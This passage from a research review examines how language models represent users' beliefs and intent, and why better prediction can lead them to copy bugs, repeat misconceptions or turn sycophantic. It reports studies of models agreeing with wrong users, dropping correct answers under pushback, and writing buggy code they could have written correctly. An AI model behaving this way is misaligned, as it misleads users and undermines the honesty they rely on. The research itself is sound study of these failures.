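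The researchers then steered the attention heads where the probes did best. Steering towards "Noor believes this" had almost no effect. Steering towards "Noor believes this and it is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, so the steering did more than shift its answers in one direction.

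The results for the second model they tested, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, are less convincing. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true beliefs, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. This looks mostly like a change of bias, similar to what Kouwenhoven and colleagues produced with their "thinks" vector.

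The belief directions also improved predictions of what characters with false beliefs would do. Without any new training, they raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%, with little loss of accuracy when the characters' beliefs were true. This suggests that the models use some of the same information to answer questions about beliefs and about actions. The result also fits the finding that models can often identify a belief without using it to predict behaviour.

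Both models had been through post-training, so the study can't show whether pretraining alone would be enough. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 extension to several model families and sizes, which found that belief representations improve with both size and instruction tuning. This is the closest result of this kind to a trend with size, but it concerns characters' beliefs rather than intent, and it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of loss. The extension also found that representations of characters' beliefs were sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt, while representations of the facts were fairly stable.

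### Units shared by theory of mind and pragmatics

If understanding implied meaning depends on reasoning about minds, models that are good at one should be good at the other, and damaging the parts of a model that support one should impair both. *On Emergent Social World Models*, by Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues, tests both predictions.

The researchers first tested 48 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Average accuracy on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.68, so each accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. Larger models and post-trained models did better on both, so general ability could explain much of the correlation. But when the researchers controlled for size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of grammar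 and entailment did.

For the second prediction, the researchers borrowed a method from brain imaging and compared a model's activations on pairs of matched tasks, only one of which requires thinking about a mind. In one pair, the first task is to predict where Tom will look for his keys after he drops them in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The second is to give a bus's departure time as listed on a printed timetable that is now out of date. Both tasks involve outdated information, but only the first involves a person's belief. The researchers selected the units (individual numbers in the activations) that differed most between the two kinds of task, at most 1% of the total, and set them to zero. As a control, they set the same number of unresponsive units to zero.

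Disabling the responsive units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than disabling the control units did, on average across 20 models and eight ways of selecting the units. Accuracy on grammar and entailment didn't reliably fall. The researchers call this "suggestive evidence" that theory of mind and pragmatics share mechanisms inside the models.

The effect seems quite small. Disabling the responsive units lowered pragmatics scores by 0.30 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, only 0.07 more than disabling the control units did. Theory of mind scores fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than with the control units. Taken at face value, these figures mean that disabling any units would have caused most of the drop. The researchers had also predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than grammar and entailment, but they couldn't establish this.

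The researchers designed one comparison to find units for communicative intent, by having models judge whether remarks were literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless. Disabling the units it selected did not have the predicted effect, which the researchers find puzzling. The overall result came mainly from comparisons based on false beliefs and on economic games. Disabling the units selected by those comparisons impaired the ability to track moving objects about as much as it impaired theory of mind and pragmatics. The units shared by these abilities may therefore partly keep track of where things are, which helps in following any story.

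The size of the effect did not differ reliably between small, medium and large models. The researchers warn that their conclusions depend on whether the tests measure the abilities they are supposed to, and that switching off groups of units gives only a coarse picture of how a model works.

### What models infer about the user

Assistants also represent facts about the person they are talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Language models played the users in the training conversations. The best probes were 94–98% accurate on new conversations of the same sort.

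They trained these probes on the model's activations at the end of an added sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is". They trained a second set at the end of the user's own last message, where the model is preparing to answer. The second set was slightly less accurate, at 91–96%, but steered better, changing the replies as intended for 93–100% of test questions, compared with 80–93% for the first. This is another case in which the best directions for reading were not the best for steering. In one surprising example, the model suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers lowered its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

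Nineteen people then used the system with the probes' estimates on display. After six exchanges, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on artificial users. Wrong estimates could still match the model's behavior. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model represented him as a woman. A model can thus act on a wrong representation of the user, so an accurate readout of that representation is not evidence that the model understands the user. In the follow-up *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report similar representations in several open-weight chatbots.

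*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI research organization Transluce, deals with this problem by separating the truth about a user from the model's "revealed belief" about that user. To find the revealed belief, the researchers add a question whose answer depends on the user. If the model answers "Where can I renew my driver's license?" with an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as someone who lives in Japan.

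Choi and colleagues then trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the user from the original model's activations. On real conversations from the PRISM collection, this decoder matched the revealed belief of Llama 3.1 8B about the user's gender 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Asking Llama directly gave the right answer 56% of the time. With Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder got 47% right, while direct questions got 26% or 6%, depending on the format. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. Another likely reason is that post-training makes models less likely to guess someone's gender. In either case, a model that answers a direct question poorly may still have inferred something about the user.

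A decoder that read only one middle layer was about as good at reading as one that read every layer, but steering through it was much less effective at changing the model's behaviour.

These studies examine people's attributes, not their goals. The same retired teacher may want a quick answer on Monday and a long explanation on Tuesday. Knowing that someone is a beginner helps in guessing what they want, but it leaves most of that unknown. All the models were chat models, so the results don't show how much of what the studies found comes from pretraining.

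### The missing comparison with loss

No published study appears to have tracked a probe for a speaker's or user's intent across checkpoints or against measured loss. Kwon's main test covers models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, but the probe scores at least 99% on all of them, so the test can't show a trend. The closest evidence comes from the harder test about difficulties. Within the Qwen family, the probe scored 74% on the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% on the 7-billion and 86% on the 14-billion. This is weak evidence that larger models represent unstated intents more clearly. But each score comes from 80 messages and has a standard error of about four or five points, and the probe scored 82% on both Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

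Rivière and colleagues and Kouwenhoven's group followed models through pretraining, but they tested how well checkpoints predicted the end of false-belief stories and did not probe what the models represented. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed checkpoints, but for moral content. One set of sentence pairs differed in a single morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the probe reached about 95% accuracy after 4,000 training steps, or roughly 8 billion tokens, and stayed level for the remaining 32,000 steps in the study.

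An easy probe for intent would probably also level off long before the loss stopped falling. Harder contrasts become detectable later. Reblitz-Richardson also used pairs in which the moral difference depends on the whole sentence, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. The probe first did clearly better than chance on these after about 5,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the single loaded words. Researchers can also add random noise to the activations and measure how much it takes to make the probe fail. When Reblitz-Richardson trained one model further on three different sets of text, probe accuracy was 74–75% each time, but the amount of noise the probe could withstand differed.

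A study of intent could use Kwon's unstated contrasts on the public OLMo or Pythia checkpoints and report each checkpoint's loss on conversation and the probe's accuracy. If accuracy rose as loss fell, that would be the first direct evidence that better prediction improves the representation of intent. If accuracy levelled off early, later improvements in behaviour would need another explanation. The study would need little computing, since Reblitz-Richardson's main experiments took about six hours on a laptop.

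## When better prediction means copying errors instead of serving the user

A model can infer something true about a person and help them less as a result. This is clearest in code, because tests can show whether a program works. If a programmer's file already contains several mistakes, the next function will probably contain one too. A good predictor therefore continues the file with faulty code, although the programmer wants code that works.

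### Why bugs predict more bugs

Suppose that one programmer in five is careless and puts a bug in half of all functions, while the rest put a bug in one function in twenty. Before reading any of a file, a predictor should expect a bug in 14% of functions. After three buggy functions, the odds that the author is careless are

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^3}{0.8 \times 0.05^3} = 250$$

to one, and the chance of a bug in the fourth function is about 50%. After three clean functions, it is about 7%. A weaker model that ignored the earlier code would predict 14% in both cases. In the files that begin with three buggy functions, this would cost it about half a bit of extra loss on whether the next function has a bug. Lower loss therefore means a bigger difference between the code a model writes after good examples and after bad ones.

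### The Codex experiment

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this on Codex, an early family of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters. They made Codex by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code, still only to predict the next token. Loss on code kept out of training fell by about 9% with each doubling of the parameters, so this experiment is more closely linked to measured loss than most.

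"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" used 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and a set of tests. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of these solutions is supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the first planet is further from the Sun than the second. Each prompt showed three solved problems, either all correct or all subtly buggy, followed by a new problem for Codex to solve. The bugs were only in the solved problems, so they didn't make the new one any harder.

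Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. However, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models wrote correct code after buggy examples more often than smaller models did. A user with a buggy file was still better off with the larger model, even though it fell further short of its ability.

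The growing gap is also weaker evidence than it looks. If buggy examples reduced every model's success rate by a fifth, a small model's rate might fall from 10% to 8% and a large model's from 40% to 32%. The gap would grow from 2 points to 8 even though the larger model was no more inclined to copy.

Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned with a user's intent if it can produce the output the user prefers, and can tell that the user prefers it, but produces another. This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on whether the model has intentions of its own. Codex could clearly produce better code, since it did so when given clean examples. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing, that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect the instruction to write correct code.

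A rival explanation is that buggy code is unusual input that confuses the model. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much, because public code contains plenty of mistakes and they had chosen common kinds, such as counting one too many. That is plausible, but it is an argument about the training data, not a measurement. The share of programs that pass their tests can't show which explanation is right, because it would fall whether the model was imitating the bugs or confused by them.

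### Bugs in the code being completed

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models a problem and the first part of a solution, which contained a bug. In one set of problems, they created the bug by reversing a single operator, such as changing a plus to a minus. The other set used real contest entries that had failed, for example because of missing quotation marks around a letter, and paired each with the same person's later successful entry. The table gives the percentage of completed programs that passed all tests, for three sizes of the CodeGen model.

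| | Correct beginning | Beginning removed | Buggy beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed operator, 350M | 43.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Reversed operator, 2B | 54.9 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Reversed operator, 16B | 68.9 | 20.2 | 4.4 |
| Real error, 350M | 27.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Real error, 2B | 37.8 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Real error, 16B | 49.4 | 17.6 | 8.0 |

Models did worse with a buggy beginning than with none. As with Codex, larger models scored higher, but the gap between clean and buggy beginnings widened, from 42.3 points to 64.5 for reversed operators. The share of successes that survived the bug still rose from under 2% to about 6%, so the gap can widen while the proportional loss shrinks.

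These low scores don't measure how readily the models copy bugs, because a working program had to get around an error already in its first half. In 90% of the cases where the 2-billion-parameter model succeeded with the correct beginning and failed with the buggy one, its most common completion was the same for both. Dinh and colleagues also attached the completions it wrote for buggy beginnings to the correct ones. When the bug was a reversed operator, 40.8% of the resulting programs worked, not far below the 54.9% for completions written for the correct beginnings. The model had mostly written reasonable code for a program without the bug, rather than imitating a careless programmer or producing incoherent code.

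With real errors, only 4.6% of the recombined programs worked, compared with 37.8%, so the faulty beginnings did lead to worse completions. The model may have been imitating a weaker programmer, or the faulty code may have made its predictions less accurate. The completions may also have fit the failed entry's plan or variable names rather than the successful one's. The study shows that a model can give someone with buggy code a bad completion for reasons other than imitation, but it doesn't settle the argument about Codex.

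A model's probabilities often reveal where a bug is even when its completions don't account for it. For each token in the code, Dinh and colleagues measured how far its probability fell below that of the model's most likely token, then picked the line with the largest gap. That line contained the reversed operator about 82% of the time and the real error about 53% of the time.

### Bugs from the training text

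Models also produce known bugs when the prompt contains no errors. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs since fixed in open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code up to each faulty line. On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the original bug, and for GPT-4o, 83% were.

That looks like memorization, but a model may also predict a mistake it has never seen if the mistake came naturally to a programmer. To separate the two explanations, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took 16,899 pairs of one-line Java bugs and fixes and searched for them in a large public collection of code on which their models had trained. For 67% of the pairs, neither version appeared. The models generated the bug far more often than the fix, especially when only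 the bug was in the collection. But bugs also outnumbered fixes when neither was there, so memorization explains only part of the result. The pairs come only from places where a programmer had made a mistake, so they don't show how often models write bugs in general.

Whether the bug or its fix scores as more probable depends on the measure. Al-Kaswan and colleagues examined pairs where only the bug had been in the training text. For StarCoder2-7B, comparing the least probable token in each version favored the fix in 78% of pairs, while comparing average surprise per token favored the bug in 56%. What a model writes depends on the probability of the whole line, not on its least likely token, so the first result is not enough to support their suggestion that the model in some sense knows the fix should be more probable.

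The 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2 were about equally prone to these bugs. If the larger versions have lower loss, as one would expect, the lower loss made little difference.

### Popular misconceptions and inverse scaling

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks with inverse scaling, where a model's performance gets worse as its prediction loss falls. They received 99 entries, awarded 11 prizes, and tested the winning tasks on models spanning about five orders of magnitude in training compute. One cause they propose is "unwanted imitation" of the bad arguments and false claims in human text, which a model must also predict to reach a low loss.

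The best-known example, TruthfulQA by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, predates the contest. It consists of questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Larger models gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones. Someone who asks such a question presumably wants the truth, but a model that predicts internet text well will often predict the misconception. Andreas's "Professor Smith" prompt showed that models make some of these errors because of whom they are imitating, not because they don't know the answer.

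Only one prize-winning task belonged to this class. It asked models whether the conclusion follows in arguments like this: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. The conclusion does follow, but larger models answered "no". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the models learned a mistake people often make with such arguments. The evidence for this is rather weak, because the right answer was always "yes", so a small model could score 100% just by favoring that word. The paid workers who checked the examples also agreed with the right answer 98.8% of the time, which would be surprising if people often made this mistake.

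Accuracy on these arguments rose again in the two largest of Google's PaLM models, though not to the level of the smallest, and GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. GPT-4's score was about the same with and without training on human feedback, so scale may have been enough. In the PaLM family, performance fell and then rose with model size on 7 of the 11 tasks, but on three of those seven the largest model still did worse than a small one.

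Other failures persisted. In one task, models had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ended in "heavy". Both versions of GPT-4 did worse than chance, usually choosing the familiar ending. In another, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including the misspelling "prios". Larger models tended to correct the misspelling, and instruction tuning made this worse in two model families. In both tasks, models tended to produce what people usually write instead of following the user's instructions.

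### Echoing what the user believes

Prediction could also make a model sycophantic (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) in much the same way as it produces bugs. If someone has just argued that free will is an illusion, the next thing they write will probably agree with that. A base model that treats its answer as a continuation of the user's writing should therefore agree too. It has inferred the user's belief correctly, but it repeats that belief even to a user who asked for an independent opinion.

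Early studies disagreed about whether sycophancy grows with scale. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback made little difference. The next year, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that agreement grew with size in PaLM base models and rose further with instruction tuning. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

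Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models at successive stages of training, in three ways. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a rebuttal, how often it sided with an opinion the user had expressed (50% would be neutral), and how often its advice protected the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a doubtful assumption. These are the percentages of sycophantic replies:

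| | Base | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
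| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

All three base models agreed with the user's opinion about 72% of the time, so a good part of this behaviour came from pretraining. Most of the increase in flattering advice occurred by the end of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Preference training, which people often blame for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, on opinions in OLMo 3, and came from a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

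Yao and colleagues measured both how far a suggestion shifts a model's probabilities and how often it changes the answer. They gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2. Its own answer leads by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ in log odds, so a suggestion that shifts the log odds by 1.5 will change the answer. If training changes those probabilities to 0.95 and 0.01, the lead grows to about 4.6, and the same shift would not change the answer. In the experiment, post-training increased these leads by a factor of about two to twenty. A post-trained model can therefore change its answer less often even if the user's suggestion shifts its log odds just as much.

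A professor's claim already had more effect on every base model than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion, the same kind had more effect on both the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Giving weight to a professor is often sensible, but much of the effect had nothing to do with what anyone believed, since merely writing "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much effect as the professor's claim. In tests with up to 72 billion parameters, suggestions had much the same effect at every model size, so there is little evidence here that lower loss makes a model more deferential.

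The results were different in conversation. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training adds this tendency to give in.

The base models' high scores for rebuttals in the table come from a different kind of rebuttal, since those that Yang and colleagues used included arguments and citations. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3. It abandoned 59% of its correct answers after the argued rebuttals and at most about 20% after the bare objection, but it switched about half the time when the user named another answer. A base model apparently changes its answer in response to a claim, much as it does when the claim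 is in the original prompt, while a post-trained model often changes its answer when the user merely disapproves.

Preference training can still amplify a model's existing tendency to agree with users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are over-represented among high-reward replies. In its standard form, this training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. If the factor for agreeing is twice the factor for correcting, agreement rises to $0.6/(0.6+0.7)$, or 46%. If it is half, agreement falls to 18%.

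Preference training can move sycophancy in either direction, as it did in the table. In all three model families, the preferred replies in the training data were on average somewhat more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by a direction in the models' activations. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Other AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of those fine-tuning examples, so some of the sycophancy that appears during fine-tuning may originally come from people's preferences.

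## How much further training it takes to get intent-following

Post-training can make a model more sycophantic, but it also makes the model answer a question about a wine stain instead of continuing with another question about carpets. There are two main explanations for why the model starts answering. The elicitation hypothesis is that a base model can already infer what people want, and post-training gets it to act on that. The imitation hypothesis is that post-training teaches a model to write text that looks like the helpful replies in its training examples.

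If post-training elicits an existing ability, a small amount should be enough, and the effect should carry over to requests unlike the training examples. A few hundred good answers about cooking and cars, for example, should also improve a model's answers about tax. If post-training teaches imitation, the model should do well only on requests close to its examples, and each new kind of request should need its own examples. Lower pretraining loss could help more under the first hypothesis, because the model's grasp of intent would come from pretraining.

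### InstructGPT and LIMA

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good replies that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative replies to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its replies.

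Raters preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If each doubling in size cuts loss by about 5%, the larger model's loss was roughly 30% lower before post-training, so a big advantage in prediction did not make up for the lack of post-training. The comparison doesn't show how much a lower loss helps when two models have had the same post-training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Adding examples of following instructions to GPT-3's prompt narrowed the gap, lowering that figure to 71%.

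InstructGPT also followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. The elicitation hypothesis predicts this, though Ouyang and colleagues only looked at examples and didn't measure success rates.

The content of the training data still mattered. When the researchers tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of standard language tasks instead, the resulting models won fewer than 30% of comparisons with a version trained only on the contractors' demonstrations, while InstructGPT won 73%. (Tests of implicature also favoured models tuned on varied instructions.)

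The following year, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested far less training, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, without any preference training. Three quarters of the examples were carefully chosen forum posts and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, raters judged the resulting model's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer it to the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 less carefully chosen examples.

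Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. Their evidence that the training generalizes is encouraging but limited. LIMA failed on 4 of 20 test prompts that were unlike any training example, compared with 6 of 50 in the main sample. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but was more likely to give a harmful answer when the user only implied a malicious purpose.

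The LIMA paper also found that loss on held-out text did not track the quality of the model's replies during fine-tuning, so the researchers chose the final version by hand. This loss differs from pretraining loss, but the result shows that a model can get better at predicting good replies without getting better at writing them.

### The shortest program that does the job

The superficial alignment hypothesis is vague about what counts as an ability and how little training counts as superficial. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in terms of computer programs. They define the complexity of a task $T$, for someone who already has a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a required score $\delta$:

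$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The program $P$ can use the weights, but they don't count towards its length. Without a model, a program that solves maths problems written in English would presumably have to be very long. The hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many such tasks if it can use a pretrained model.

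Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the best. The shortest of these generally add a prompt to the model's input. Longer ones contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers. The longest contain a small set of extra weights. The resulting lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist.

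Without adaptation, three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and the longest programs scored little higher. Half a kilobyte is far too small to encode both arithmetic and English, so most of the ability must have come from the base model.

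Instruction-following took more. The three models needed a little over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check (a word limit, for example). IFEval barely tests whether a model can infer intent, since each prompt states exactly what the reply must contain. Even an untrained network reached 26.6% after adaptation, because some of the instructions are easy to satisfy by accident.

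Pretraining mostly determines how high a model can score. The best program for an untrained version of Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of the maths problems, while the best for the pretrained version solved 67.6%. On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. Post-training raises scores further, but it mainly shortens the program needed to reach a high score. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte barely changed the score. This is partly expected, because post-training had already included the training examples for both tests.

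The measure also depends partly on prediction loss. Programs that contain training examples use the model to compress them, so the length of such a program is roughly the model's total loss on the examples. With a loss of 1 bit per token, 100 examples of 300 tokens each take up 30,000 bits. A model with a loss of 0.8 bits per token would need only 24,000, even if it learned just as much from each example. A better predictor could therefore seem easier to adapt only because it compresses the examples better.

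### Skills that keep improving

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models from three families on increasing numbers of examples. Scores on maths, coding and multi-step questions rose as a power of the number of examples, without an early plateau. On maths and the multi-step questions, formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling. If post-training taught only a format, the scores should have soon stopped rising.

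They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths version's only 0.24% of the time. This weakens the case for LIMA, which rests largely on similar preference judgements. GPT-4o was misled less often on the multi-step questions, where it preferred the version trained for the task 57% of the time and the LIMA version 20%.

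Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their version of the hypothesis requires only that a short program reach a specified high score, not that a few examples bring performance on a task to its ceiling. Improvement over thousands of examples also doesn't show that a model is learning a new ability, because it may take many examples for the model to use an existing one reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues accept that their models may partly have been learning to apply reasoning they already had. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) takes the middle position that much of the difference between base models and assistants lies in stylistic words, but that reasoning may be less superficial.

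The critics' evidence is that the LIMA version couldn't reliably solve maths problems, which is less damaging on the question of intent than it first appears. Someone who asks a maths problem wants the right answer, and there is little reason to think that the model's errors came from misinterpreting the request.

### Copying a stronger model

Researchers can test the imitation hypothesis directly by training one model on another's replies. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies from a wide range of conversations, mostly ones people had shared online. The base models often failed to follow instructions, while the imitation models stayed on task. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

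However, the imitation models did no better than the base models on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| | Base model | Trained on varied conversations | Trained on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

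Imitation training transferred ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT's reply contained a list, the most heavily trained imitation model also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model and 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT. The share of replies with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Fine-tuning improved instruction-following across varied requests, but it improved the factual accuracy scores in the last column only when the training examples were factual questions. This difference mostly reflects missing knowledge, so it supports the imitation hypothesis less than it seems to. A model can't supply facts it never learned, however well it understands what the user wants. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly helps a model extract what it learned in pretraining. They found that a larger base model improved results far more than additional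 imitation data did.

They also warn that training a model on answers it has no way of knowing may teach it to guess. A user who asks a factual question doesn't want a confident guess, so this training can make a model look more helpful while making it less helpful.

### Learning from a weaker model

Training a strong model on a weaker model's answers is a better test, because the strong model has abilities that the examples lack. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small base model on correct answers and used it as a supervisor to label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a larger base model, the student, on those labels. A second copy of the larger model, trained on correct answers, provided a ceiling. They measured how much of the gap the student recovered:

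$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would recover none of it, and one that only needed to be told what the task was might recover all of it.

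Across 22 language tasks, the largest students, which were as large as GPT-4, often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing when it was much weaker. The third task, which is the closest to user intent, was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer, as a reward model does. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. Burns and colleagues suggest that elicitation works best when the student already represents the relevant concept clearly. If so, these students may have represented user preferences less clearly than they represented the concepts needed for the language tasks.

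The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on preferences often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging after the Codex experiment, in which the harm from buggy examples grew with model size.

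That advantage may not hold when the supervisors are people. Pretraining text contains many human errors, so a base model may copy them more easily than a small model's errors, a limitation that Burns and colleagues list. They also note that their students' tasks may have been artificially easy, because the pretraining text already included examples of people doing them well.

Simple changes to the training helped. Burns and colleagues rewarded students for being confident in their own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. For the largest student and the weakest supervisor, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Extra generative training without preference labels helped most with people's preferences. This is some direct evidence that more training on prediction makes preferences easier to elicit, although the students remained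 far from the ceiling. A later theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the supervisor's quality and the training objective set the main limits, and advises against training the student for too long.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, February 2026) proposes that post-training elicits a character, extending the simulator view of base models to assistants. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, whose traits explain much of how the finished system behaves.

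In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, and each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose one character in a thousand is patiently helpful, and this character is four times as likely as the others to write each reply in the training data. Five replies multiply the odds by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, which makes them about even, and ten replies bring them to about a thousand to one. This would explain why LIMA needed so few examples. It would also explain why the effect generalizes, since a character who is helpful about cooking is also helpful about tax.

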